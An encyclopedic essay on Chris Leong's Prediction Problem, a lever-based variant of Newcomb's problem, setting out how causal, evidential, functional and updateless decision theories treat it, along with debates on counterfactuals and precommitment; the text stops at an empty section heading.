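# The Prediction Problem: Chris Leong's variant of Newcomb's problem

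## The problem and what each decision theory says about it

The Prediction Problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Chris Leong posted it on 4 July 2018 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. A very reliable predictor guesses which of two levers you will pull and pays you according to its guess. The levers themselves do nothing. Leong designed the thought experiment as a simpler version of Newcomb's problem, an older and much better-known puzzle.

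### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor examined you earlier. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both. You know these rules and that the predictor is nearly always right, and nobody can change the contents now.

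The statistician Neal (2026) summarizes the two central arguments in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that the predictor has probably foreseen this choice and filled the box, whereas if you take both, it has probably foreseen that and left the opaque box empty, so you get only $1,000. The argument for taking both is that your choice cannot change what the opaque box already holds, so you get $1,000 more whether it is full or empty.

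One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, and most who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers can answer with a story from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Suppose a friend helped to fill the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. Two-boxers can argue that since you already know what she will advise, you should follow that advice without waiting for the signal. The textbook compares the rich one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than people in economy but didn't become rich by flying business class.

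Neal counts 57 years of debate without a consensus. In the 2020 round of PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, a poll of philosophers, 39% of the 1,071 who answered this question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one, and 31% gave another answer. People outside philosophy have mostly preferred one box, but that may be partly because of how they picture the predictor. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments, and most participants chose one box in the first and two boxes in the second. Its explanation is that the second experiment did more to rule out the idea that a choice could cause the earlier prediction.

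### Three theories of choice

According to causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, meaning the average weighted by probability. In Newcomb's problem, your act has no effect on the opaque box, so CDT uses the same probability that the box is full for either act. Two-boxing therefore has an expected value exactly $1,000 higher.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, given what it indicates about the world. If you woke up after the choice with no memory of what you did, you would rather learn that you had taken one box, since you would then almost certainly be rich. Unlike CDT, EDT treats that preference as a guide to action. In the textbook's example, someone is 95% confident in the predictor, so one-boxing has an expected value of 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and two-boxing has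 an expected value of 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newest of the three. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents it as a successor to timeless decision theory, which Leong hoped to support with his levers. Under FDT, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever it is computed, including in a predictor's model of you. The paper compares you and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator influences the other, but if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can count on the other to show it too. So when you consider taking both boxes, you should imagine that the model of you also takes both, and that the opaque box is therefore probably empty. For this reason, FDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

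### The levers

In Leong's problem, an AI called Alpha scans you and predicts which of two levers you will pull. A thousand people have played before you, and Alpha was right about every one. You then pull one of the levers, neither of which does anything. Finally, Alpha pays you $1 million if it predicted that you would pull the left lever, and $1,000 if it predicted the right.

Leong designed the Prediction Problem to be even simpler than Newcomb's problem. He thought that anyone who could say exactly why you should pull the left lever could also justify one-boxing. In a later post, *Why 1-boxing doesn’t imply backwards causation*, he called the case his first attempt at explaining Newcomb's problem.

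Here are the two sets of payoffs side by side.

| Newcomb's problem | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Prediction Problem | Left predicted | Right predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 | **Pull left** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | **Pull right** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem you get the extra $1,000 by taking the transparent box, whereas in the Prediction Problem it is a consolation prize for people whom Alpha expected to pull right. In the Newcomb table, the lower row beats the upper one in both columns, so decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. In the table on the right, the two rows are identical, so neither lever dominates the other. Your choice of lever has no consequences, but it is excellent evidence about whether you are about to receive a million dollars.

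Leong's answer is to pull the left lever. He argues that different choices belong to slightly different versions of you, and that you should ask which version does best. He condensed this argument six days later in *Newcomb's Problem In One Paragraph* (2018). He did not work out the expected values, so the calculations below apply each theory's standard rule to his payoffs.

### CDT and the meaning of a tie

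Write p for the chance that Alpha predicted left. Pulling a lever has no effect on p, so CDT uses the same p for both, and each lever is worth

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

If p is one half, the expected payoff is $500,500 for either lever. You may notice yourself leaning toward the left lever and raise your estimate of p, but the payoffs stay equal because the new estimate goes into both calculations.

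The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes decision theory as recommending an option whose utility "equals or exceeds" that of every other option, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare likewise set the standard as an expected value at least as high as any rival's. Both levers meet this standard, so CDT permits you to pull left and doesn't require you to give up the million, but it gives you no reason to pull left rather than right.

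How much a follower of CDT wins therefore depends on how they break ties, which CDT leaves open. Someone who habitually goes left, and whose habit shows up in Alpha's scan, gets $1,000,000, while someone who habitually goes right gets $1,000. Neither has made a mistake according to CDT. Followers of CDT do worse in Newcomb's problem, where the theory requires two-boxing. A good predictor knows this, so they nearly always find the opaque box empty.

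One shortcut is to pull left anyway, since it might help and cannot hurt. This has some appeal if you are unsure which theory is right. Leong agreed that it would win you the money, but thought it a poor way to learn about decision theory.

The tie also depends on how Alpha works. Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the thoughts of the person it examines. On a functionalist view, which holds that a mind depends on how it works rather than what it is made of, the simulation would also be conscious, and you could not tell whether you were the simulation or the person in the room. Neal concludes that even CDT would then recommend taking one box, because the simulated choice causes the prediction. The same reasoning would break the tie between the levers. If you might be the simulation, and you care what the person in the room receives, you have a causal reason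 to pull left. Leong specifies only that Alpha scans you, and the tie holds as long as the scan does not involve a simulation that might be you.

### EDT and the size of the correlation

EDT needs two probabilities where CDT needed one. Let a be the chance that Alpha predicted left given that you pull left, and b the chance that it predicted left given that you pull right. The left lever is worth a × $1,000,000 + (1 − a) × $1,000. The right lever is worth the same with b in place of a. Subtract the second from the first and you get

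(a − b) × $999,000.

So the left lever is better whenever a is even slightly greater than b. Newcomb's problem requires a larger gap. There, a is the chance that the predictor foresaw one-boxing given that you take one box, and b is that chance given that you take both. The expected value of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing is (a − b) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive only when a − b exceeds 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing is better when that accuracy is above 50.05%, the break-even figure given in *The Expected Value Approach to Newcomb’s Problem*, a LessWrong post.

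EDT gives different answers to the two problems when the predictor's accuracy is between those two thresholds. If the predictor is right 50.01% of the time, for example, EDT values the left lever $199.80 above the right, but two-boxing $800 above one-boxing. The answers differ because acting for the sake of good news means giving up $1,000 in the original problem, and Leong's version removes that cost.

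Leong also considered an Alpha that recognises everyone who will pull left, but mistakes one in ten right-pullers for left-pullers and pays them accordingly. Here a = 1 and b = 0.1. The left lever is worth $1,000,000 and the right lever is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900, a gap of $899,100.

Two qualifications apply to EDT's verdict. First, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT can compare two acts only if you give each some chance of happening. If you are already certain that you will pull right, the probability of a prediction given that you pull left is undefined. The second is the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defense", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Eells argued that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has the evidence her choice would provide, so she learns nothing more about the prediction from choosing. If he is right,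 a equals b, and EDT recommends two boxes in Newcomb's problem and reaches the same tie as CDT with the levers. Critics reply that people often don't know their own motives well enough, or don't know how those motives lead to a choice. This reply seems strongest if Alpha understands you better than you understand yourself.

### FDT's route to the left lever

FDT also favours the left lever, by the same amount as EDT. If you suppose that your decision procedure outputs "left", Alpha's model of you also outputs "left", apart from Alpha's errors, so the chance that Alpha predicted left is a. If you suppose that the procedure outputs "right", that chance is b. The rest of the calculation is the same as EDT's.

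EDT and FDT let the prediction vary with the act for different reasons. EDT requires only that the two be correlated, while FDT requires that the correlation arise because Alpha is, in effect, working out what you will do. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Taking up smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, so standard EDT advises against it. FDT advises you to smoke if you enjoy it, since a lesion does not contain a model of your reasoning. Similarly, if Alpha were replaced by a gene that triggers the million-dollar payment and also makes its carriers pull left, EDT would still recommend the left lever, while FDT would agree with CDT that neither lever is better.

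This distinction leaves FDT with an unsolved problem. Your procedure has only one output for a given input, just as 6288 + 1048 has only one answer, so applying FDT means working out what would follow if the procedure gave an output that it does not give. Claims of this kind are called logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory general account of them, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. With Alpha the answer seems clear enough, because in the story Alpha's predictions match what people do.

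### Putting a price on the left lever

Now suppose that pulling the left lever costs $1,000. It then nets $999,000 if Alpha predicted left and nothing if Alpha predicted right, while the right lever still pays $1,000,000 or $1,000. This is Newcomb's problem with $999,000 in the opaque box. Raising Alpha's top payment to $1,001,000 as well would make the payoffs match the original exactly. The right lever now dominates, so CDT requires you to pull it.

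A one-cent charge for pulling the left lever would be enough to make CDT require the right one, and a one-cent reward would make it require the left. By contrast, with the Alpha that fails to identify one in ten people who pull the right lever, EDT and FDT would both have you pay up to $899,100 to pull the left lever, even though it does nothing.

This matters for Leong's plan of explaining the levers first and the boxes afterwards. Someone could hold that the prediction may break a tie but may never outweigh a sure gain of money. That person pulls left when it is free, pulls right when left costs $1,000, and takes both boxes. An argument from the left lever to one-boxing has to show that the prediction gives you a strong enough reason to give up $1,000.

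## Leong's argument: which alternatives should a determined agent compare?

Leong's case for the left lever, and for one-boxing, depends on what you imagine when you ask what would happen if you chose differently. Under CDT, you hold Alpha's prediction fixed and change only the pull. Leong argued in 2018 that this situation could never arise. If you instead imagine one that could, he thought, the comparison must include the million as well as the $1,000.

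### Only one possible act

The argument starts from Alpha's record of predicting nearly every choice from an earlier scan. If people had libertarian free will, meaning the power to make choices that nothing in the past settles, Alpha could not do this unless the choices somehow caused the earlier predictions. In that case, pulling left would cause the payment and there would be no puzzle. So Leong sets libertarian free will aside and assumes determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Alpha could also do well in a world with a little chance in it, but Leong thought that this made no important difference.

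Given exactly who you are when you face the levers, you can pull only one of them, though you don't yet know which. Leong concludes that "What should I do?" is a misleading question, because it assumes a single fixed "I" with several acts open to it. When you deliberate, you go through a set of imagined cases, one of which is actual. Each case pairs a decision with the version of you who would make it, so Leong has you compare versions of yourself.

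### The student and the exam

Leong argues that deliberation can have a point even if only one act is possible. He gives the example of a student who has an exam on Friday and could either study or go to the beach. The student reasons that in a deterministic world the result is already fixed, so he may as well go to the beach. But the result is fixed only because whether he studies is fixed too. If he is going to pass, that is partly because he is going to study.

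*Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* retells the story with two ways of looking at the world. "Raw reality" is the world as it is, with one act and one result. Either the student studies and passes, or he goes to the beach and fails. "Augmented reality" adds imagined alternatives to that world, so it contains both pairs. The student notices that raw reality contains only one result, and wrongly infers that he would get that result in every alternative.

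Two-boxers don't defend the student either. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, uses nearly the same case to show how a payoff table can mislead. If the columns are "will pass" and "won't pass", skipping the work looks better in both, because the student has more fun whatever the result. But that table is adequate only if the student is sure that studying has no effect on passing. A two-boxer can therefore say that the student's mistake was to ignore what studying causes, and that the levers cause nothing. The story shows that deliberation makes sense in a determined world, but Leong still needs a reason to let the alternatives differ in their past as well as their future.

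### Point and timeless counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an imagined case that departs from the facts. Leong distinguishes two kinds. In a *point counterfactual*, only your act differs, and your past and character stay the same. In a *timeless counterfactual*, named after timeless decision theory, you differ too, so that the past, the prediction and the act are consistent. Anna Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009), part of a LessWrong series that Leong recommends, listed timeless counterfactuals among three ways of using a causal diagram to work out what would happen. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Leong renamed his two kinds decision counterfactuals and raw counterfactuals.

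Suppose you are going to pull the left lever, and Alpha, which never errs, has predicted this. In the point counterfactual, everything stays the same until the last instant, when your hand goes to the right lever for no reason. Alpha still predicted left, so you still get $1 million. In the timeless counterfactual, you were going to pull right all along, the scan detected this, and you get $1,000.

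Leong also applied the distinction to the fallible Alpha. He pictured its errors as the work of a ten-sided die: Alpha identifies a right-puller correctly unless the die shows a ten. These are all the consistent combinations:

| Die shows | You pull left | You pull right |
|---|---|---|
| **1 to 9** | Alpha predicted left: $1,000,000 | Alpha predicted right: $1,000 |
| **10** | Alpha predicted left: $1,000,000 | Alpha predicted left: $1,000,000 |

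If an agent pulls left and the die shows four, changing only the pull gives a case where the agent pulls right, Alpha predicted left, and the die shows four. No cell in the table matches that case. If the die shows ten, the same change gives a combination that can occur. So the point counterfactual describes a possible combination on only one roll in ten.

In this table the left lever is never worse than the right, and it is better on nine rolls out of ten. But the levers tied when the columns were Alpha's two predictions. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, show that dominance in Newcomb's problem also depends on how you sort the possibilities. Two-boxing dominates if you sort them by what was predicted, but neither choice dominates if you sort them by whether the prediction was right. They would trust the table sorted by what was predicted whenever you know that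 your act has no influence on the prediction. Leong would not, because some of the alternatives in it are impossible.

Under determinism, though, every point counterfactual is impossible, including the ones people rely on every day. Leong wrote in 2019 that point counterfactuals are useful because they approximate consistent ones, and tracing each change all the way back would take a lot of work. For example, if you choose a cheese sandwich over a ham one, a version of you who would have chosen ham must have had a slightly different brain this morning. But the sandwiches would have been the same, so you can ignore the difference. The approximation fails when changing you would also change something around you that affects the payoff, such as Alpha's prediction.

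### A different past without backwards causation

In July 2018 Leong addressed the apparent problem that your pull must affect a prediction Alpha made earlier. Leong asked why the predictor would make a different prediction about a different version of you, rather than how your decision can affect the past. That question is easy to answer, because the predictor examined someone different.

*Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* gives the longer reply, which is that only one case is factual and you construct the others. You do this by starting with a changed act and reasoning back to a past that could have produced it. But within each constructed case, your brain state leads to the scan and the scan leads to the prediction, so every cause comes before its effect. Leong adds that if someone defines backwards causation so broadly that any difference in the past counts, he could concede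 that it exists and ask why it matters.

This seems a good answer to the charge of backwards causation, but it leaves open whether you should choose by comparing these cases. On that question, Leong relies on the intuition that a counterfactual should be something that could have happened, and he acknowledges that he has no complete theory of counterfactuals.

### The two-boxer's reply

Leong found it odd that two-boxers count the $1,000 they gain because of their decision but not the $1 million they miss out on because of who they are. The philosopher David Lewis had already explained why in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". He argued that the predictor reserved its riches for irrational people, so one-boxers' wealth is no sign that they chose well.

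Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, make the same point with rooms. One-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains more than $1 million, and two-boxers in a room that contains $1,000. This difference in luck explains why one-boxers end up richer. A two-boxer in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* concludes that the mark of rationality is the wealth you create over the long run, rather than the wealth you end up with. By that measure, we can't use the levers to tell good choosers from bad ones, because pulling them creates no wealth.

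Leong agrees about the facts, and says that an agent only has to exist to trigger Alpha's payment. But Alpha pays you for being someone who will pull left, and you can't be that person and pull right, whereas you could have the same height whichever lever you pulled. Lewis could accept this too and still say that you should assess only what your choice adds to a situation already in place.

But Spencer and Wells don't think holding the prediction fixed always works. In one of their cases, you can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has distributed $100 between the boxes. It put all the money in B if it predicted you would take A, all of it in A if it predicted you would take B, and $50 in each if it predicted you would take the envelope. According to CDT, the expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more and beats the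 envelope. Yet whichever box you pick is probably empty. Spencer and Wells would take the envelope. They argue that CDT can't guide you here because settling on a box gives you reason to think the other is better. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem doesn't undermine itself in this way, so they still recommend it.

Lewis called the dispute with one-boxers a standoff. He found that they need not even admit that a predictor *could* reward irrationality. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. The same goes for two-boxing. If EDT ranks the two equally, the predictor never leaves the million, and two-boxing is $1,000 better. Every option leads to a contradiction, so one-boxers can consistently keep treating their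 wealth as evidence that they chose rationally.

### Joe's father

Letting the past vary with the act can lead to strange advice when a gene influences both the act and the outcome. In a case from Nozick's 1969 paper, a man whom Schmidtz and Wright call Joe knows that his father was either Stu or Tom. Stu had a fatal inherited disease that is linked to a taste for academic life, and Tom did not. Joe must choose between graduate school and baseball, and slightly prefers graduate school. Craig (1987) reproduces Nozick's payoffs in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*. If Stu was the father, graduate school is worth −20 and baseball −25. If Tom was, graduate school is worth 100 and baseball 95.

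Graduate school is better by 5 whoever Joe's father was, but choosing it is evidence that his father was Stu. Joe is worse off by 120 if Stu was his father, so EDT recommends baseball whenever the probability that Stu was the father is more than 5/120 (about four percentage points) higher given graduate school than given baseball. Nozick called this advice "perfectly wild", because nothing Joe does now can change who his father was.

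Whether Leong's method gives the same advice depends on how Joe's past can differ. A Joe who plays baseball might have a different father, or he might have the same father but have met a good coach at fifteen. If the gene merely inclines him toward academic life, both histories are consistent, and the second leaves his risk of disease unchanged. If the gene determines his choice, only the first is consistent, so Joe should choose baseball if he compares only consistent cases.

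The lever case, like the gene case, involves a common cause, since an earlier state of your brain produces both Alpha's prediction and your pull. Pointing out that a gene is not a predictor therefore isn't enough to distinguish them. FDT separates the two cases by whether the prediction comes from working out your decision. Leong did say that Alpha's payment depends on your "internal algorithm", which suggests a similar distinction, but his 2018 test requires only that the past and the act be consistent with each other.

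Nozick's example has its own weakness. Joe's preference for academic life is probably as good a clue to who his father is as his choice, so playing baseball for the sake of his health would be little evidence that Tom was his father. Eells's tickle defense is based on this idea. The example avoids the problem only if the gene affects Joe's decisions without affecting his preferences, and it is hard to see how it could.

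### How far the past should change

The levers raise a similar problem if Alpha can err. Under determinism, a version of you who pulls right must have a different past, but the difference could be tiny. Perhaps a few neurons differed in a way too fine for the scan to register. That version is consistent, pulls right and still collects the million. The die avoids this problem because Alpha's errors depend only on the roll. Without it, Leong needs a reason to favour the versions that Alpha predicts correctly.

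Horgan had tried to provide one in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981). Philosophers often take "if I had pulled right, I would have got $1,000" to be about the possible worlds most like ours in which I pull right. Lewis judges likeness largely by how much of the actual past a world preserves, so on his view Alpha's prediction stays the same. Horgan argued that in Newcomb's problem it matters more to preserve the predictor's accuracy, even if the past then has to differ slightly. Philosophers call counterfactuals that change the past in this way "backtracking". According to Craig, Horgan reasoned that you should disregard worlds in which the predictor is wrong about you because, even before you form any view about what you will choose, you are virtually certain that it is right.

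Isaac Levi objected that a predictor with a good record isn't necessarily likely to be right about *you*. Suppose it makes 10 predictions of one-boxing, 9 of them right, and 990 predictions of two-boxing, 891 of them right. It is right nine times out of ten for both kinds of prediction, but only 9 of the 108 people who took one box found the million. Horgan replied by stipulating that nearly all one-boxers get the million and nearly all two-boxers don't. Leong's thousand correct predictions rule out Levi's worry in the same way, as long as each lever was pulled by some of those players.

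Eells thought that Horgan's argument was circular, and Horgan denied it. But Horgan later called the debate a "hopeless stalemate", because a two-boxer can consistently refuse to justify the ordinary reading with anything but more counterfactuals. Craig thought Horgan had conceded too much. He argued that people who disagree about how to read counterfactuals should settle the disagreement without assuming any counterfactuals. Even if Horgan had won, the dispute might have continued. John Martin Fischer argued that two-boxers could accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still take both boxes, though Carlson (1998) argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that this fails.

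### If the past settles your choice

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* comes closest to Leong's starting point and supports part of his argument. Kment discusses a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You are certain that determinism is true and must either raise your arm or keep it down. The bet is on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that you keep it down.

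| | The past guarantees arm down | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise your arm** | $10 | −$1 |
| **Keep it down** | $1 | −$10 |

Raising your arm pays more in both columns, so if you hold the past fixed, as CDT usually does, you should raise it. But if you raise your arm, the past cannot have guaranteed that you would keep it down, so you lose $1 and cannot win the $10 prize. If you keep it down, you win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep your arm down, and Leong's timeless counterfactuals lead to the same conclusion.

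Kment's rule is to assess each act assuming it is compatible with all the facts you cannot influence. If you are certain that those facts settle what you do, the rule matches EDT, so you should take one box. If you are certain that they don't, it matches CDT, so you should take both. If you are unsure, you combine the two assessments, weighted by probability.

The comparison therefore depends heavily on the small amount of chance that Leong set aside. In Kment's example, you are 99% confident in the predictor and think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the past settles your choice, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If the past makes one choice 99.99% likely, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. With the levers, the same change would turn the left lever's clear advantage into a tie.

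Kment considers the objection that such a small difference in belief shouldn't matter so much. He replies that under determinism, assuming that one-boxing is compatible with the past means assuming that you will one-box, which is strong evidence that the box is full. With even a little chance, both acts are compatible with the past, so the assumption is no evidence about the box. This large effect is still hard to accept, but Leong can't avoid it just by saying that chance makes no difference. If the past is compatible with pulling either lever, you could pull the right lever after Alpha predicted the left, and Leong's complaint that point counterfactuals are impossible no longer applies.

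Kment's rule also has an awkward result for Joe. If he is certain that his past settles his career, and his choice is still evidence about his father, then under the rule he should go by the evidence and play baseball.

### From altered agents to logical counterfactuals

In comparing acts, FDT changes more than CDT does, because it changes Alpha's model of you as well as your act. In 2019 Leong counted this as progress but thought that an inconsistency remained. Suppose your decision procedure f selects act a in situation x, so that f(x) = a. To assess another act b, an FDT agent has to work out what would follow if f(x) = b. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals, which Yudkowsky and Soares left open.

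Leong describes two ways to make sense of the question. The first is to assume that f(x) = b and block the steps that would lead to a contradiction. The second, which he prefers as a foundation, is to replace f with a different procedure, f′, that selects b, and to make the same replacement in everything that depends on f. In FDT's example of the two calculators, this would mean imagining both machines running a slightly different program, with arithmetic unchanged.

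But many procedures select b, and f′ has to resemble f in the right ways. Leong's post calls these similarities "as of yet unstated". With a perfect Alpha, the omission doesn't matter, because every procedure that selects the right lever earns $1,000. It matters a great deal for Joe, because one altered version of him has a different father and another has only a different coach. Requiring too much resemblance also causes a problem, because if f′ must still be a procedure that gets the most money, there may be no procedure other than f to consider. Leong avoids this in simple cases by having an outside observer compare the agents, and in harder ones by erasing some of what the agent knows about itself.

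In later posts, Leong came to treat counterfactuals as circular, because defending one way of constructing them requires considering what would happen if people used it, which is itself a counterfactual question. By January 2022 he was offering a $1,000 prize for work on the idea. If he is right, neither side can settle how to read counterfactuals, as Craig demands, without already assuming some.

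## Precommitment and updateless choice

Two-boxers and one-boxers agree that, before the prediction, you should bind yourself to take one box, or to pull the left lever, if you can and the predictor will notice. Even CDT recommends this, because binding yourself at that stage causes the predictor to expect that choice. If Alpha never errs, a follower of CDT should pay up to $999,000 before the scan, but nothing after it, for a device that makes them pull left rather than right. The two sides disagree about people who reach the levers or the boxes without having had the chance to bind themselves.

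### Playing your part in the best strategy

In the comments under Leong's post, one commenter preferred to ask which decision theory you would program into an AI that others might copy or inspect, and concluded that the AI should play the best overall strategy rather than look for the best move at each point. Leong replied that everyone accepts precommitment when it is available, and that the hard case is an agent who hasn't precommitted.

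The commenter answered that followers of updateless decision theory (UDT) don't need to precommit. Wei Dai first described UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent works out which policy (a rule for responding to anything it might observe) looked best before it learned its situation, and then follows that policy. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as doing "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". The commenter thought precommitment is a problem only for followers of CDT, and asked why anyone would follow CDT.

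Leong objected that this defends UDT by appealing to what you should do if you had precommitted, and a two-boxer will point out that you haven't. The commenter replied that choosing move by move needs defending, while playing the best strategy does not. In poker, for example, good players bet aggressively on their weakest hands, even though folding is tempting, because otherwise an aggressive bet would reveal a strong hand and opponents would fold.

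The commenter acknowledged that poker players learn about each other over many hands, but thought that having a predictor is equivalent. A two-boxer can disagree, because bluffing today changes how your opponents play tomorrow, an effect CDT counts, whereas taking one box has no effect on the prediction.

Even in a single hand of poker, choosing a strategy isn't clearly better than choosing move by move. Suppose the pot holds $100, your hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless, and you can bet another $100. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, you bet all your unbeatable hands and half your worthless ones, and your opponent calls half your bets. A bluff then wins $100 half the time and loses $100 half the time, so it is worth the same as giving up. Someone choosing move by move may therefore bluff, just as CDT permits pulling the left lever.

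A card game in *Embedded Agency* is a better example for the commenter's purpose. Alice receives a High or Low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is High. Alice loses p² dollars. They play only once, but Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks. If she always hides her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents. If she shows only Low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can infer that a hidden card is High and she loses $1, for an average loss of 50 cents. Under UDT, Alice therefore hides a Low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents.

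The game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks you for money after you lose a coin toss. If you had won, it would have paid you far more, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after losing. The LessWrong wiki's *Updateless decision theory* points out that CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay, though before the toss both would have favoured agreeing to pay. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes the same comparison as the commenter, saying that a decision problem starts to become a game when a predictor considers what you would do in situations that may never arise.

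The commenter is right that choosing move by move isn't automatically the default. If a theory would have you pay to stop yourself from following its later advice, its defenders should explain why. Defenders of CDT can explain that a commitment made before the prediction affects it, while one-boxing afterwards doesn't. Defenders of UDT have to explain why Alice, when she holds a Low card, should give up 25 cents for the sake of a case that she knows isn't actual. Demski and Garrabrant also acknowledge that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. The burden of proof seems about equal on both sides, and the poker example doesn't change that.

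### Formal and effective precommitment

Leong answered that whatever you choose, you were already precommitted to choosing it. He set this out in full on 27 August 2018. A *formal precommitment* is a deliberate step such as signing a binding contract, putting up assets as security or rewriting your own code. You have an *effective precommitment* whenever it is already settled how you will act, even if you don't know it. Given determinism, this covers every choice you make.

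People usually want formal precommitments from each other because they can't read each other's minds well enough to do without them, but a perfect predictor doesn't need them. Leong suspected that people insist on formal precommitment partly because they picture the predictor as a very shrewd human. According to *Pre-Commitment*, a 2021 AI Alignment Forum wiki entry that Leong helped to write, a precommitment binds you as long as you actually follow through on it, but it can win you the million only if the predictor can detect it.

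This answers the worry that you can't get the million because you never explicitly precommitted. It doesn't yet give you a reason to take one box, because people who take both were also effectively precommitted to their choice. Leong advises choosing the act it would be good to have been precommitted to, and says you will then discover that you were. A two-boxer can accept this but reply that the discovery is only good news about what is in the box.

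Two-boxers who endorse precommitment also mean something narrower by it than Leong does. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz takes it to mean turning your future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. He is willing to accept that ideally rational agents who knew about the boxes in advance would bind themselves and so end up taking one box, but he denies that anyone could rationally *decide* to take one. An effective precommitment requires no such step and still leaves you with a decision to make, so Leong can't use the agreement about binding to show that two-boxers should accept his view.

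*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes FDT as providing the benefits of commitment without requiring a binding promise. In its example, a traveller is stranded in a desert, and a driver will rescue them only if he expects to be paid in town. A follower of CDT knows that they won't pay once they are safe, and wishes they could make a binding promise. A follower of FDT assumes that an accurate predictor can see their decision process as clearly as a public promise, so they would pay in town, and the driver rescues them.

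You could also commit now, before any predictor examines you. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. He compares it to telling yourself at night to get up early. You could keep the commitment out of loyalty to your past self even while judging the act irrational, so a two-boxer could make it without giving up CDT. But the commitment comes too late for someone Alpha scanned yesterday.

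It is also unclear whether a general commitment to one-boxing would pay. In Schwarz's problem Newcomb's Revenge, the two boxes are the same, but a demon fills the opaque one only for people she expects to take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. People committed to one-boxing in the original get $1,000, and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. If you will face exactly one of the two problems and the predictions are perfect, being a one-boxer pays only if the chance of facing the original is above about 50.025%.

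A reader of Schwarz's blog replied that people reward trustworthy characters all the time, while vengeful demons are rare. That seems right about everyday life, but the reply makes the case for being a one-boxer depend on which predictors you are likely to meet.

### Does a predicted agent make decisions?

One commenter on Leong's August post objected that if everything you do is settled in advance, you aren't making decisions, so it makes no sense to call you a decision-making agent. Leong referred back to the student and the exam and said that deciding only requires constructing alternatives.

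He also suggested imagining that you submit a computer program to a game whose organiser can read its code. This makes perfect prediction easy to picture, and some programs clearly earn more than others. But you choose the program before the organiser reads it, so this is again the case everyone agrees about.

A second objection was that "rational agent" has no settled meaning in Newcomb's problem. Decision theorists usually represent an agent's choices as branches of a tree and calculate the payoff from the path taken. The predictor fills the box at an earlier branch, so the contents can't depend on what the agent does later. The commenter argued that a perfect predictor breaks this model, and that there is then no fact about what a rational agent would do. We can still ask the different and much easier question of whether people disposed to one-box end up richer.

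Leong replied that if the usual model fails, we can build another, and that timeless decision theory and UDT show how. The commenter accepted that we could, but saw no reason for everyone to call the new agent rational. Two people could agree on every fact about the world and mathematics and still prefer different decision theories, because they mean slightly different things by "rational".

Another participant answered that we can test a definition against the story, and that the classical theories leave out part of the story, namely what the predictor knows about the agent. This is a reasonable reply to the idea that any definition will do. However, it doesn't settle the disagreement about how to use this information, because a two-boxer can use the predictor's record to estimate whether the box is full and still deny that the estimate should vary with the choice.

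### Choosing by dice

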